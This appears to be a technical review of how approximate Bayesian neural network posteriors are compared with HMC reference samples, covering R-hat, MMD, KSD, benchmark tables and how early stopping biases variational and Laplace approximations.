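| | Yao and colleagues (2019) | Izmailov and colleagues (2021) | Staber and Da Veiga (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | about 150 weights in regression | ResNet-20 image classifier | 2,651 to 20,501 weights |
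| Leapfrog steps per iteration | 100 | 70,248 | 10,000 |
| Samples kept | 500 | 720, from three chains | 300, from three chains |

The 2019 sampler started with a step size of 0.002, so each path had a length of 0.2. The later formula would give a length of about 1.57 for the same prior. Yao and colleagues partly compensated for the short paths by running 50,000 iterations and discarding the first 40,000. They also adjusted the step size during the run.

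### What R-hat checks

A single chain cannot reveal regions that it has never visited. Researchers therefore start several chains from different random weights and check whether they agree. The usual check is a diagnostic called R-hat, written $\hat R$. It applies to any single number computed from the weights, such as one weight or the predicted probability of one class for one test image. Suppose there are $M$ chains of $N$ samples each. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain, and let $V$ be the variance of the $M$ chain averages. The version that Izmailov and colleagues use is

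$$\hat R = \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W + V}{W} - \frac{N-1}{MN}.$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution for long enough, $V$ is close to zero and $\hat R$ is close to 1. If they are stuck in different regions, $V$ is large relative to $W$, which makes $\hat R$ large. Many other versions of $\hat R$ take a square root, so thresholds are not directly comparable between papers.

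A common threshold is 1.1, which is fairly lenient. With three chains of 240 samples, the formula gives 1.1 when the standard deviation of the chain averages is about 28% of the standard deviation within a chain.

Because $\hat R$ only measures whether the chains agree, it can be near 1 even when they all miss the same region of the posterior. The classical formula can also overlook disagreement. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) points out that it fails when a chain has heavy tails or when the chains have different variances. For example, if two chains both have mean 0 but standard deviations 1 and 3, then $V = 0$ and $\hat R$ is almost exactly 1. The paper proposes a version based on the ranks of the samples that works in both cases.

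### Why the weights can fail while the predictions pass

A minimal example is a network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$. Suppose the best-fitting slope is about 1. One chain settles near $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and another near $w_1 = w_2 = -1$, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 within its chain. For either weight, the within-chain variance is $W = 0.01$ and the variance of the chain means is $V = 2$, so $\hat R$ is about 301. For the slope $w_1 w_2$, the two chains have the same average, so $\hat R$ is about 1. Neither chain has visited the other's region, but this does not affect predictions because both regions contain the same functions.

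Larger networks show the same pattern. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023) compares $\hat R$ for the weights of linear models and neural networks on four datasets. The values are much worse for the networks, mainly because the posterior has many peaks. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports reasonably good mixing for the outputs but weaker diagnostics for the weights, even with 5,000 warm-up iterations and 2,000 samples per chain. Adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics did not appreciably change the predictions.

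However, predictions do not always mix well. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found substantial differences between the functions that different chains sampled, even though the model was well calibrated. It argues that a convergence measure should not penalise these differences, because visiting different peaks is useful, and proposes splitting each chain into consecutive pieces and computing $\hat R$ across the pieces. This can detect that a chain is still drifting, but not whether the chains represent each region in the right proportion. For example, if one region has 90% of the posterior probability and another has 10%, two chains that are each stuck in a different region will give both regions a weight of 50%.

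Even a perfect match for every individual weight would say little about predictions. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, drew up to 10 million posterior samples to study networks with more units than they need. They begin with a linear network of $M$ hidden units, whose slope is

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}.$$

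If the data determine $\beta$ exactly, each weight has mean zero and a variance that approaches its prior variance as $M$ grows. The two weights of a hidden unit have a covariance of $\beta/M$. With $M = 100$ hidden units, a slope of $\beta = 1$ and a prior variance of 1, their correlation is about 0.01.

These tiny correlations contain all the information the data provide about the slope. The slope is exactly 1 under the exact posterior. An approximation with independent Gaussian weights could match all the means and nearly all the variances, but its slope would have mean 0 and standard deviation 10, effectively the same as under the prior. Comparing predictions is therefore usually more informative than comparing one weight at a time.

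### Rewarded in one task and penalised in another

The cubic example of Yao and colleagues belongs to a pair of regression tasks that they designed for this purpose. In the cubic task, the prior allows more variation than the data contain. In the other, the curve is $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$, the noise has standard deviation 0.2, and the variation in the data roughly matches the prior. Only two of the 82 training inputs in the second task lie between −2 and 2. The table compares HMC with six of the ten methods:

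| Method | Cubic task: test log-likelihood | Cubic task: interval width | Matched task: test log-likelihood | Matched task: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 0.86 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 0.86 |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 0.75 |
| Black-box alpha | −0.48 | 3.21 | −5.41 | 0.78 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 0.84 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 0.46 |
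| PBP | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 0.32 |

Black-box alpha is a relative of variational inference that minimises a different divergence. All methods have a coverage of 1.00 in the cubic task.

Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) had the best score in the cubic task and the worst in the matched task, although it made the same error of having almost no uncertainty about the weights in both. Noise alone requires a 95% interval 1.96 wide in the cubic task and 0.78 wide in the matched task, and PBP's average widths were only 2.01 and 0.81. This did not hurt its score in the cubic task, because its mean forecast was nearly right. In the matched task its RMSE was 2.92, so the overly narrow forecasts greatly lowered its score.

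The ranking of stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) changed in the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues judged its forecasts the most similar to HMC's, though somewhat too wide, yet it had the lowest score in the cubic task, where seven of the ten methods beat HMC. It had the highest score in the matched task, but its lead over HMC there, 0.13, is smaller than the spread of about 0.3 that they report for each of the two methods.

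PBP's RMSE of 0.12 in the cubic task already suggested that the test targets contained no noise, and its log-likelihood confirms this. On targets with noise of standard deviation 0.5, even the true process would score only

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e \times 0.25) \approx -0.73$$

on average, with a standard error of 0.05 for 200 points. PBP's −0.25 is far above that. On noise-free targets, a forecast with standard deviation 0.5 and an RMSE of 0.12 would score $-0.226 - 0.029 = -0.255$, which matches the reported value.

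The noise-free targets probably don't explain PBP's win, even though such targets favour narrow forecasts. With noise added, the best constant standard deviation for PBP's forecast would be $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.514$, close to the 0.513 implied by its average interval width. HMC would still have had the larger error and unnecessarily wide intervals.

Yao and colleagues conclude that predictive measures can serve as a proxy for fidelity to the exact posterior on data where that posterior predicts well. Even in the matched task, the agreement is imperfect. Black-box alpha has a higher test log-likelihood than the deep ensemble, but the ensemble is much closer to HMC in RMSE (0.85 for HMC, 0.90 for the ensemble and 1.86 for black-box alpha), coverage and interval width. Black-box alpha's results also varied greatly between runs, so its log-likelihood advantage of 1.24 may be due to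 chance. A more basic problem is that checking whether the exact posterior predicts well requires HMC, which takes too much computation for large networks.

Average interval width can't safely replace a full comparison with HMC. In the cubic task, Bayes by Backprop's intervals were slightly wider than HMC's on average, but the plots show too little uncertainty in the gap, so the intervals must have been too wide elsewhere.

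A further experiment suggests why methods designed to capture correlations between weights did no better. Yao and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the HMC samples from the cubic task, matching their means and covariances. Its predictions still had a very different mean and variance from HMC's. The individual weights had nearly Gaussian distributions, so the missing structure must lie in dependencies between weights that covariances don't capture. Starting three of the variational methods from the mean of the HMC samples did not help much, so a bad starting point probably doesn't explain their errors.

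### Measuring the distance from the reference

Yao and colleagues judged closeness to HMC largely from plots and summary statistics. Staber and Da Veiga instead computed distances between samples. They compared 14 algorithms, including HMC, on four synthetic regression problems, using 500 training sets per problem and ten step sizes for most methods.

Their first distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two points. For samples $w, w'$ from the approximation and $v, v'$ from HMC,

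$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(w, w') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v, v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(w, v).$$

With the kernel they chose, this reduces to

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|w - v\| - \mathbb{E}\|w - w'\| - \mathbb{E}\|v - v'\|.$$

The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it grows when samples from different distributions are further apart than samples from the same one. Staber and Da Veiga computed it for the weights and for the networks' predictions (which they call function space).

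Their second distance, the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), needs no HMC samples. It uses the gradient of the log posterior, $s(w) = \nabla L(w)$, which anyone can compute. If $w$ follows the exact posterior, then for every smooth vector-valued function $g$ that does not grow too fast,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(w)\cdot g(w) + \nabla\cdot g(w)\big] = 0.$$

For a standard Gaussian posterior in one dimension, $s(w) = -w$. Taking $g(w) = w$ gives $\mathbb{E}[1 - w^2] = 0$, which holds for variance 1. An approximation with variance 0.25 gives 0.75 instead, so the equation exposes it as too narrow. The KSD is the largest violation over a whole family of functions $g$. A kernel defines the family and gives the maximum in closed form:

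$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KSD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{w, w' \sim q}\big[\, & s(w)^\top s(w')\,k + s(w)^\top \nabla_{w'}k \\
& + s(w')^\top \nabla_w k + \nabla_w\cdot\nabla_{w'}k \,\big],
\end{aligned}$$

where $k$ stands for $k(w, w')$.

The first problem uses the curve $\cos(2x) + \sin(x)$, noise of standard deviation 0.2 and a network with 10,401 weights. Staber and Da Veiga measure accuracy by $Q^2$, the share of the targets' variance that the mean forecast explains. SWAG reached a $Q^2$ of 0.99, but its marginal coverage never exceeded 0.20 at any step size, compared with the intended 0.95. At the step size with the highest $Q^2$, its coverage was 0.03.

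This coverage must refer to intervals for the curve, without the noise. The curve has a variance of about 1, so no forecast could explain more than about 96% of the variance of noisy targets. A $Q^2$ of 0.99 therefore implies noise-free targets and errors of about 0.1. Intervals wide enough for the noise would almost always have contained the curve, so SWAG's coverage of 0.20 reflects its weight uncertainty alone. If its errors were Gaussian, its intervals were about an eighth as wide as they needed to be.

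In function space, a low MMD usually accompanied a method's best coverage and $Q^2$. SWAG, which had one of the lowest MMDs, is a striking exception. For a one-dimensional example of how this can happen, suppose HMC's predictions at some input have a standard deviation of 0.05. An approximation with the right mean and no uncertainty has an MMD of only 0.15, while one with the right spread and a mean that is off by 0.25 has an MMD of 0.62. When the reference is narrow, MMD is much more sensitive to errors in the mean than to lost uncertainty.

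In weight space, MMD was a poor guide to performance. For SGLD, it increased with the step size, but the largest step sizes gave the best predictions. Deep ensembles were closest to HMC in both weight space and function space. Their closeness in weight space may be partly due to initialization. Staber and Da Veiga trained 200 networks from weights drawn from the prior, a standard Gaussian. If many weights in a large network stay near the prior under the exact posterior, as Kobialka and colleagues found, an ensemble can resemble the posterior partly because training left those weights near their starting values.

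KSD was the least reliable of these distances. SWAG and deep ensembles had the lowest KSD values, although one had terrible coverage and the other could reach exactly 0.95. The Laplace approximation had by far the highest values, between $10^5$ and $10^7$, with a $Q^2$ of 0.99 and a coverage of 0.99. Its intervals were too wide, but its predictions were not nearly as bad as those KSD values would imply. The values are probably so high because samples from a Gaussian in 10,401 dimensions often land outside the curved region where the posterior is high, and the gradient outside that region is enormous.

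KSD also hardly responds to how mass is divided between well-separated peaks, a known weakness that Staber and Da Veiga point out. Suppose the posterior puts 90% of its mass on one peak and 10% on another. Changing these proportions only adds a constant to the log density near each peak, so the gradient there stays the same. An approximation that splits its mass evenly therefore has a KSD close to zero, even though its predictions may be badly wrong.

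Coverage was also misleading. A variant of SGLD that uses the MAP weights to reduce gradient noise reached a coverage of 0.94 with a $Q^2$ of about −1,000. Its intervals contained the curve only because they were far too wide.

SGLD can look valid on a single training set even though its marginal coverage, the average over training sets, is too low. At the step size with the best $Q^2$, that average was 0.71. As a hypothetical example, the coverage on a single training set (PICP) could be 0.95 for 30% of the sets and 0.60 for the rest. A researcher with only one set would then have a 30% chance of finding perfect coverage, and more test points would not reveal that the average is too low.

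### A modern image classifier

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 Google TPU chips and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Each sample took about an hour. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. The run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

About 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. For a text classifier trained on film reviews, the figure was 98%. Most weights also had a small $\hat R$, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

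They used two measures to compare other methods with HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which both give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the test images:

$$\frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{n=1}^{N^*}\frac12\sum_{j}\big|\,p_{\mathrm{HMC}}(j \mid x_n^*) - p_q(j \mid x_n^*)\,\big|.$$

The row for HMC compares one chain with the other two combined:

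| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 91.98 | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.46 | 90.96 | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 |
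| Single trained network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 |

Accuracy is a good guide to fidelity here. Ranking the methods by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by total variation, except that the deep ensemble and the preconditioned sampler swap places. In a separate comparison with SGLD, variational inference, deep ensembles and a single network, HMC had the highest accuracy and test log-likelihood, though it lost this lead on corrupted images. When the reference predicts best, moving closer to it tends to improve predictions, as in Yao and colleagues' matched task.

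Equally accurate methods can make different predictions. SGHMC with a cyclical step size is as accurate as a single HMC chain, but it predicts a different class from HMC on 7.3% of the images. The deep ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, although many people regard ensembles as non-Bayesian. According to the paper's text, the ensemble is closer to HMC in total variation on CIFAR-10 than SGLD and SGHMC are, but the paper's figures show it slightly farther away than both.

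The methods rank differently on calibration than on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, HMC was underconfident, and the deep ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated. SGLD and the preconditioned sampler matched HMC's calibration curve more closely than those two did. Choosing the best approximation by calibration would have favoured variational inference, which was further from HMC than every other method except the single network.

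A smaller experiment shows that test log-likelihood can change little even when sampling errors grow. Izmailov and colleagues ran 50 iterations of HMC without the accept-or-reject correction at several step sizes. As the step size rose from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, the average probability that the correction would have accepted a proposal fell from 72% to 22%, which indicates a much less accurate simulation. The test log-likelihood fell only from −0.331 to −0.341. At a step size of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, it dropped to −0.895.

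### How far can the reference be trusted?

We cannot prove that a finite run has converged. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that HMC may never reach regions that contain most of the posterior mass. Their results also contain some evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, although they report finding none. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities had an $\hat R$ of 1.1 or more, and a single chain disagreed with the other two on 6% of the images.

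The reference's error limits what the comparison can establish. Let $d$ be total variation. By the triangle inequality,

$$\big|\,d(q, \mathrm{HMC}) - d(\mathrm{HMC}, \text{exact})\,\big| \;\le\; d(q, \text{exact}) \;\le\; d(q, \mathrm{HMC}) + d(\mathrm{HMC}, \text{exact}).$$

If the chains differ from the exact forecast only by independent random errors, a distance of 0.074 between one chain and the other two implies an error of about 0.035 for all three combined. The best sampler, at 0.099 from HMC, would then be between 0.064 and 0.134 from the exact forecast, and the deep ensemble between 0.080 and 0.150. These ranges overlap, so the order of the closest methods is not certain. It is more certain that variational inference and the single network rank last. This calculation would not reveal an error shared by all three chains.

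*The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) gives a more worrying example. Sheinkman and Wade used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of HMC that sets its own path length, on 500 observations of a one-dimensional curve. They deliberately left out test log-likelihood, citing Deshpande and colleagues. In networks with up to 2,000 hidden units, NUTS predicted the curve more accurately than variational inference, but its intervals for the curve were much too narrow. Its coverage was almost zero on inputs outside the training range. They suggest that the chain may have mixed poorly.

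Poor mixing is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. As the discussion of coverage showed, exact intervals can also be too narrow for a particular curve. The stated prior for the noise level is a half-normal distribution with parameter 0.001, which strongly favours noise far smaller than the data contained. A model that underestimates the noise will give intervals for the curve that are too narrow, even with perfect inference. Variational inference's intervals may then have been wider because it approximated the posterior poorly. With sigmoid units and a width of 1,000 or more, the approximation was so poor that it reverted to the prior regardless of the data. A better reference would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

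Newer samplers can produce a reference with less computation, but some give up the guarantee of exactness that makes HMC useful for this purpose. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* starts its chains from the members of a deep ensemble and omits the accept-or-reject correction, relying on a small step size to limit the resulting error. On a protein dataset, it took about 20 minutes of sampling, compared with 153 minutes for an ensemble of NUTS chains. It also had the higher held-out log predictive density on all six regression datasets. Neither result shows which sampler was closer to the posterior, and only NUTS would converge to the exact posterior if run indefinitely.

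In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) speed up full-batch HMC with an initial variational fit and report results for networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters. The speedup makes HMC comparisons practical for many more researchers and would also allow comparisons on many training sets. The main conclusions in each of the 2019 and 2021 studies were based on very few training sets, and Zhan and colleagues have since found that rankings of predictive scores can reverse as the training set grows.

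The 2021 HMC runs remain the standard for modern image classifiers. In July 2026, the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still cited them as the gold-standard reference and as confirmation that low-compute approximations often differ substantially from the posterior. The evidence for that difference is stronger than the evidence that the runs are a gold standard. Several methods were further from the HMC chains than the chains were from each other, but the chains still disagreed on one image in seventeen.

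## How does early stopping bias the comparison?

Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data stops improving and keeps the weights with the lowest loss. This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but it selects an approximate posterior by how well it predicts, before the comparison with the exact posterior. If the approximation's uncertainty starts small and grows slowly, stopping early will usually leave the approximation too narrow, and the validation loss may not show this.

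### What the rule does to each method

A typical early-stopping rule checks the validation loss after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Because the loss is noisy, the rule stops training only after perhaps 20 epochs without improvement, then restores the weights from the best epoch.

For a single network, early stopping acts like a stronger prior. The weights usually start small and grow during training, so stopping early keeps them smaller than the MAP weights. *GRADSTOP* (Jamshidi, Seppäläinen and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a linear model with squared loss, early stopping is equivalent to the kind of penalty that a Gaussian prior gives. The stopped network is no longer the MAP estimate for the stated prior, but stopping early doesn't remove any weight uncertainty, because a single network doesn't represent any.

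In a variational posterior, the means and standard deviations of the weights can converge at different speeds. The means determine most of the fit, so the validation loss may level off while many standard deviations are still close to their starting values.

The Laplace approximation assumes that training has reached a peak of the posterior. Unlu and Aitchison (2021), in *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks*, write it as

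$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(w^*,\, -H(w^*)^{-1}\big),$$

where $w^*$ is the peak and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log posterior. At a peak the gradient is zero, so the formula can omit it. At an early stopping point the gradient is not zero, and the Gaussian has the wrong centre.

The approximation's width can also be wrong. In a two-class classifier, each training point adds curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. Suppose full training would give $p = 0.98$ at typical training points, but training stops at $p = 0.90$. Then $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 instead of about 0.02. If nothing else changes and the prior is weak, the approximation is less than half as wide as it would be at the peak. Away from a peak, the log posterior can also curve upwards in some directions, where the formula gives a negative variance. A common remedy is to replace $-H$ with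 a matrix that cannot give negative variances, such as the Fisher information.

For a sampler, stopping early means keeping a short chain. Consider an idealised Langevin sampler that starts at the peak of a Gaussian posterior. After time $t$, its variance in a direction with curvature $h$ is

$$\frac{1}{h}\big(1 - e^{-2ht}\big).$$

At $t = 0.1$, a direction with $h = 100$ already has its full standard deviation of 0.1, but a direction with $h = 1$ has a standard deviation of 0.43 instead of 1. The short chain's samples therefore spread too little in the directions that the data constrain least, which often supply the uncertainty far from the data.

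Researchers don't select the HMC reference samples this way. They discard the initial samples and keep every later one, including those that predict the validation data badly. Holding out validation data can also make the two methods target different posteriors, for example if the approximate method trains on 90% of the data and HMC trains on all of it. A fair comparison uses the same training set for both.

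### A variational posterior that stops too soon

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the loss of uncertainty can be. Take a weight with a standard Gaussian prior that the training data do not constrain at all. Its variational distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ starts at 0.05. Since the likelihood does not depend on this weight, $\sigma$ enters the objective only through the KL divergence from the prior:

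$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\big(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\big), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial \log\sigma} = \sigma^2 - 1.$$

The minimum is at $\sigma = 1$, which is also the weight's standard deviation under the exact posterior. To reach it from the initial value of 0.05, $\log\sigma$ has to rise by $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 moves $\log\sigma$ by about 0.001 per step, so this takes about 3,000 steps, or more if the steps shrink near the end. If the validation loss is lowest at step 500, early stopping leaves $\sigma$ at only $0.05\,e^{0.5} \approx 0.08$.

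Now suppose this weight multiplies the output of a hidden unit that is 0 at every training and validation input, but 1 at some input beyond the range of the data. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and no uncertainty about the other weights, the forecasts develop as follows:

| Step | Standard deviation of the weight | Forecast standard deviation at validation inputs | Forecast standard deviation beyond the data |
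|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |

The forecasts at the validation inputs never change, so this weight doesn't affect when training stops. At test points beyond the data, the lost uncertainty could lower the score and so be detected, but it could also raise the score. If the true curve there is at the centre of the forecast, the expected score is −0.73 for the posterior stopped at step 500 and −1.13 for the converged one. If the curve is 1 unit from the centre, the scores are −2.67 and −1.53. The stopped posterior is equally far from the exact one in both cases.

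A validation set can easily miss such a region, as the data of Yao and colleagues show. The cubic task has no validation inputs in its gap, which covers a quarter of the test range, and the matched task has only 2 of its 22 validation inputs in the middle third. But they ran every method until convergence, so early stopping probably does not explain the narrow forecasts they found.

Small starting standard deviations are deliberate and still common. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which builds weight matrices from smaller factors, recommends starting them at 0.1 or 0.01 times the scale of the means. This keeps sampling noise from overwhelming the data early in training. But a standard deviation that starts at a hundredth of its final value needs about 4,600 steps to reach it at the rate in the example.

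Unlu and Aitchison came closest to testing this effect. They started the standard deviations 3 log units below the prior's, the same ratio of 0.05 as in the illustration. They multiplied the learning rate for $\log\sigma$ by 1, 3, 10 or 30 and trained for 200 epochs. The runs that came closer to convergence did worse on the test set. Someone choosing between these runs by test score would have picked one whose standard deviations had not finished growing. Unlu and Aitchison warn that benchmarks of standard variational inference risk this mistake.

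This experiment isolates the effect of incomplete convergence, but it doesn't test stopping at the best validation loss, because every run trained for the same number of epochs. It also doesn't compare the results with HMC. A direct test would save one variational run at its best validation loss and again at convergence, then measure how far each saved approximation is from the samples of a long HMC run. No published experiment seems to have done this.

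Another of their results suggests why narrow posteriors can do well. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, standard variational inference had a test NLL of 1.49 when they averaged the forecasts of ten weight samples. Using only the mean weights, which discards all the weight uncertainty, improved the NLL to 1.29. Some of the difference may come from using only ten samples, and on CIFAR-10 averaging the samples did slightly better than using the mean weights, at 0.35 against 0.37.

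Early stopping keeps an approximation near its starting point, so the direction of the bias depends on where it starts. Approximations usually start narrow, and stopping early leaves them too narrow. Training to convergence does not guarantee enough uncertainty either. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes an experiment that began with an approximation fitted to the mean and variance of a reference posterior's predictions. After 100,000 more iterations with the ordinary variational objective, the approximation had too little uncertainty between groups of data points, so stopping sooner would have left it closer to the reference.

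### When stopping early improves the forecasts

There is good evidence that early stopping can reduce overconfidence in single networks. Guo and colleagues observed in 2017 that log loss starts to overfit before accuracy does, as Berta and colleagues recount in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Once a network separates the training classes well, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. It still makes errors on new data, so the extra confidence raises the test loss even while accuracy holds steady or improves. Stopping at the lowest validation loss avoids some of this overconfidence. In a variational network, stopping there could make forecasts less overconfident near the data but leave the posterior too narrow elsewhere.

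Even for prediction, the usual rule of keeping the epoch with the lowest total loss is generally optimal for neither calibration error nor refinement error, because the two reach their minima at different epochs. Berta and colleagues propose fitting temperature scaling to the validation set after every epoch and keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. This selects for low refinement error, and the final temperature scaling then reduces the calibration error.

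They tested the rule on two image classifiers, with ten training runs for each combination of network and dataset. The table gives the mean test log loss, with temperature scaling at the end in every case:

| Dataset | ResNet-18, usual rule | ResNet-18, new rule | WideResNet, usual rule | WideResNet, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
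| SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain was about 3% on CIFAR-100 and almost nothing on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On tabular data, the results were noisy for small datasets, and the advantage became clear at around 10,000 observations.

Changing only the stopping rule lowered ResNet-18's log loss on CIFAR-100 by 0.032. Kim took a smaller difference, 0.011 on another image dataset, as a sign of better convergence. If two inference methods stop by different rules, a gap of that size may have nothing to do with their posteriors.

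The new rule tends to stop training later, which would give slow-growing standard deviations more time to increase. That would be a side effect, because the rule is still based on predictions at the validation inputs. In the illustration above, the new rule, like the old one, would be unaffected by the weight that matters only beyond the data.

Early stopping does not always improve calibration, even in single networks. In *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) trained two networks, DeSurv and DeepHit, to predict deaths from breast cancer and from other causes. On data from 1,936 patients, they compared training for a fixed 300 epochs with stopping early after 20 epochs without improvement. Training for the fixed 300 epochs gave better calibration and a lower integrated Brier score, which averages the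 squared error of the predicted risks over time. The score was 0.152 against 0.184 for DeSurv and 0.156 against 0.163 for DeepHit.

The evidence is modest because it comes from one dataset split into five folds, and the confidence intervals overlap. DeSurv's median scores, 0.152 and 0.156, were much closer than its means, so one or two bad folds must account for most of the gap between the means. The hyper-parameter search also used early stopping, which therefore affected which settings were chosen as well as how long the networks trained. Sierra and colleagues suspect that this biased the search towards each network's own loss and away from the Brier score they were using to choose settings. Their fixed-budget networks could also use dropout and weight decay against overfitting, which may have made early stopping less necessary.

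### The distribution behind a partly trained network

There is also a Bayesian argument for early stopping. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) treats a partly trained network as a random draw. The starting weights come from some distribution $q_0$, such as the prior. Each training step changes the weights, so after $t$ steps they follow a new distribution $q_t$. One training run gives one draw from $q_t$, and an ensemble of runs gives several.

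If $q_0$ is the prior, the sequence starts there and eventually collapses towards point masses at the peaks. Both ends approximate the posterior badly, and early stopping gives a distribution in between. The number of steps then acts like a variational parameter that controls the trade-off between fit to the data and spread.

A Gaussian posterior shows the limits of this choice. Suppose the weights start with standard deviation 1, and gradient descent uses a step size of $\alpha$. In a direction with curvature $h$, the distance to the peak shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha h$ at each step, so after $t$ steps the standard deviation is $(1-\alpha h)^t$. The exact posterior's is $1/\sqrt{h}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, take a steep direction with $h = 100$ and a flat one with $h = 4$:

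| Steps | Steep direction (exact value 0.10) | Flat direction (exact value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 173 | 0.00000001 | 0.50 |

No single stopping time is right for both. Maclaurin and colleagues describe this as a collapse into thin filaments, which can be orders of magnitude narrower than the posterior in some directions.

Weights that the data do not constrain behave differently in an ensemble than in the variational illustration. Maclaurin and colleagues draw the starting weights from the prior and optimise only the likelihood, so these weights never move. Their distribution correctly keeps the prior's full width no matter when training stops. An ensemble can therefore preserve uncertainty that a variational posterior with a narrow start would lack, but only if its starting weights are as spread out as the prior.

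Maclaurin and colleagues also estimate how good each $q_t$ is without validation data. They track how much each step reduces the entropy, a measure of spread:

$$S[q_{t+1}] - S[q_t] = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log \big|\det\big(I - \alpha H_t\big)\big|\big],$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Adding the expected log of likelihood times prior to the entropy gives the variational objective, which rises as $q_t$ gets closer to the posterior in KL divergence. On a small housing dataset, this estimate peaked at about the same iteration as the held-out likelihood. That is evidence that a validation rule can find roughly the best distribution in the sequence, even if the best one is still far from the posterior.

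In another experiment, by contrast, they modified gradient descent to move more slowly where the gradient is small, which delays the collapse. On handwritten digits, this raised the estimated objective but, as Maclaurin and colleagues report in their slides, made the predictions worse. The model was the same throughout, so a higher objective means a distribution closer to the posterior. Validation loss would have favoured the version further from the posterior. However, the objective is an approximate estimate, and they caution that weights with no effect on the predictions can make the entropy estimate too low.

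Jamshidi and colleagues use early stopping to draw a sample from the posterior instead of to find the weights that predict best. At each step, their method uses the training gradients to estimate the fraction of posterior mass where the density is no higher than at the current weights. For exact posterior draws, this fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the method draws a uniform random number and keeps the weights whose fraction is closest to it. The method needs no validation set, but it assumes that the posterior is roughly Gaussian near the peak.

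If the estimates are accurate, the stopped weights have about the right distribution of posterior density, but they may still be in the wrong places. Exact draws surround the peak in every direction, whereas repeated draws along one optimiser path all lie on a single curve towards it, which cannot represent the posterior's spread in thousands of dimensions.

### Samplers that start from trained networks

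Early stopping does less harm when it only supplies a starting point for a sampler, because in theory the starting weights do not affect the distribution that a chain eventually samples. Vehtari, Särkkä and Lampinen proposed this use in *On MCMC Sampling in Bayesian MLP Neural Networks*. Good starting weights let them avoid a long warm-up on an image-reconstruction problem with 2,490 weights.

The starting points still mattered. Ten chains of 200 iterations misclassified 8.6% of pixels, compared with 9.2% for one chain of 2,000 iterations, which took about the same computation. A plot of one parameter showed that the ten chains were sampling different regions, although the usual checks suggested that they had converged.

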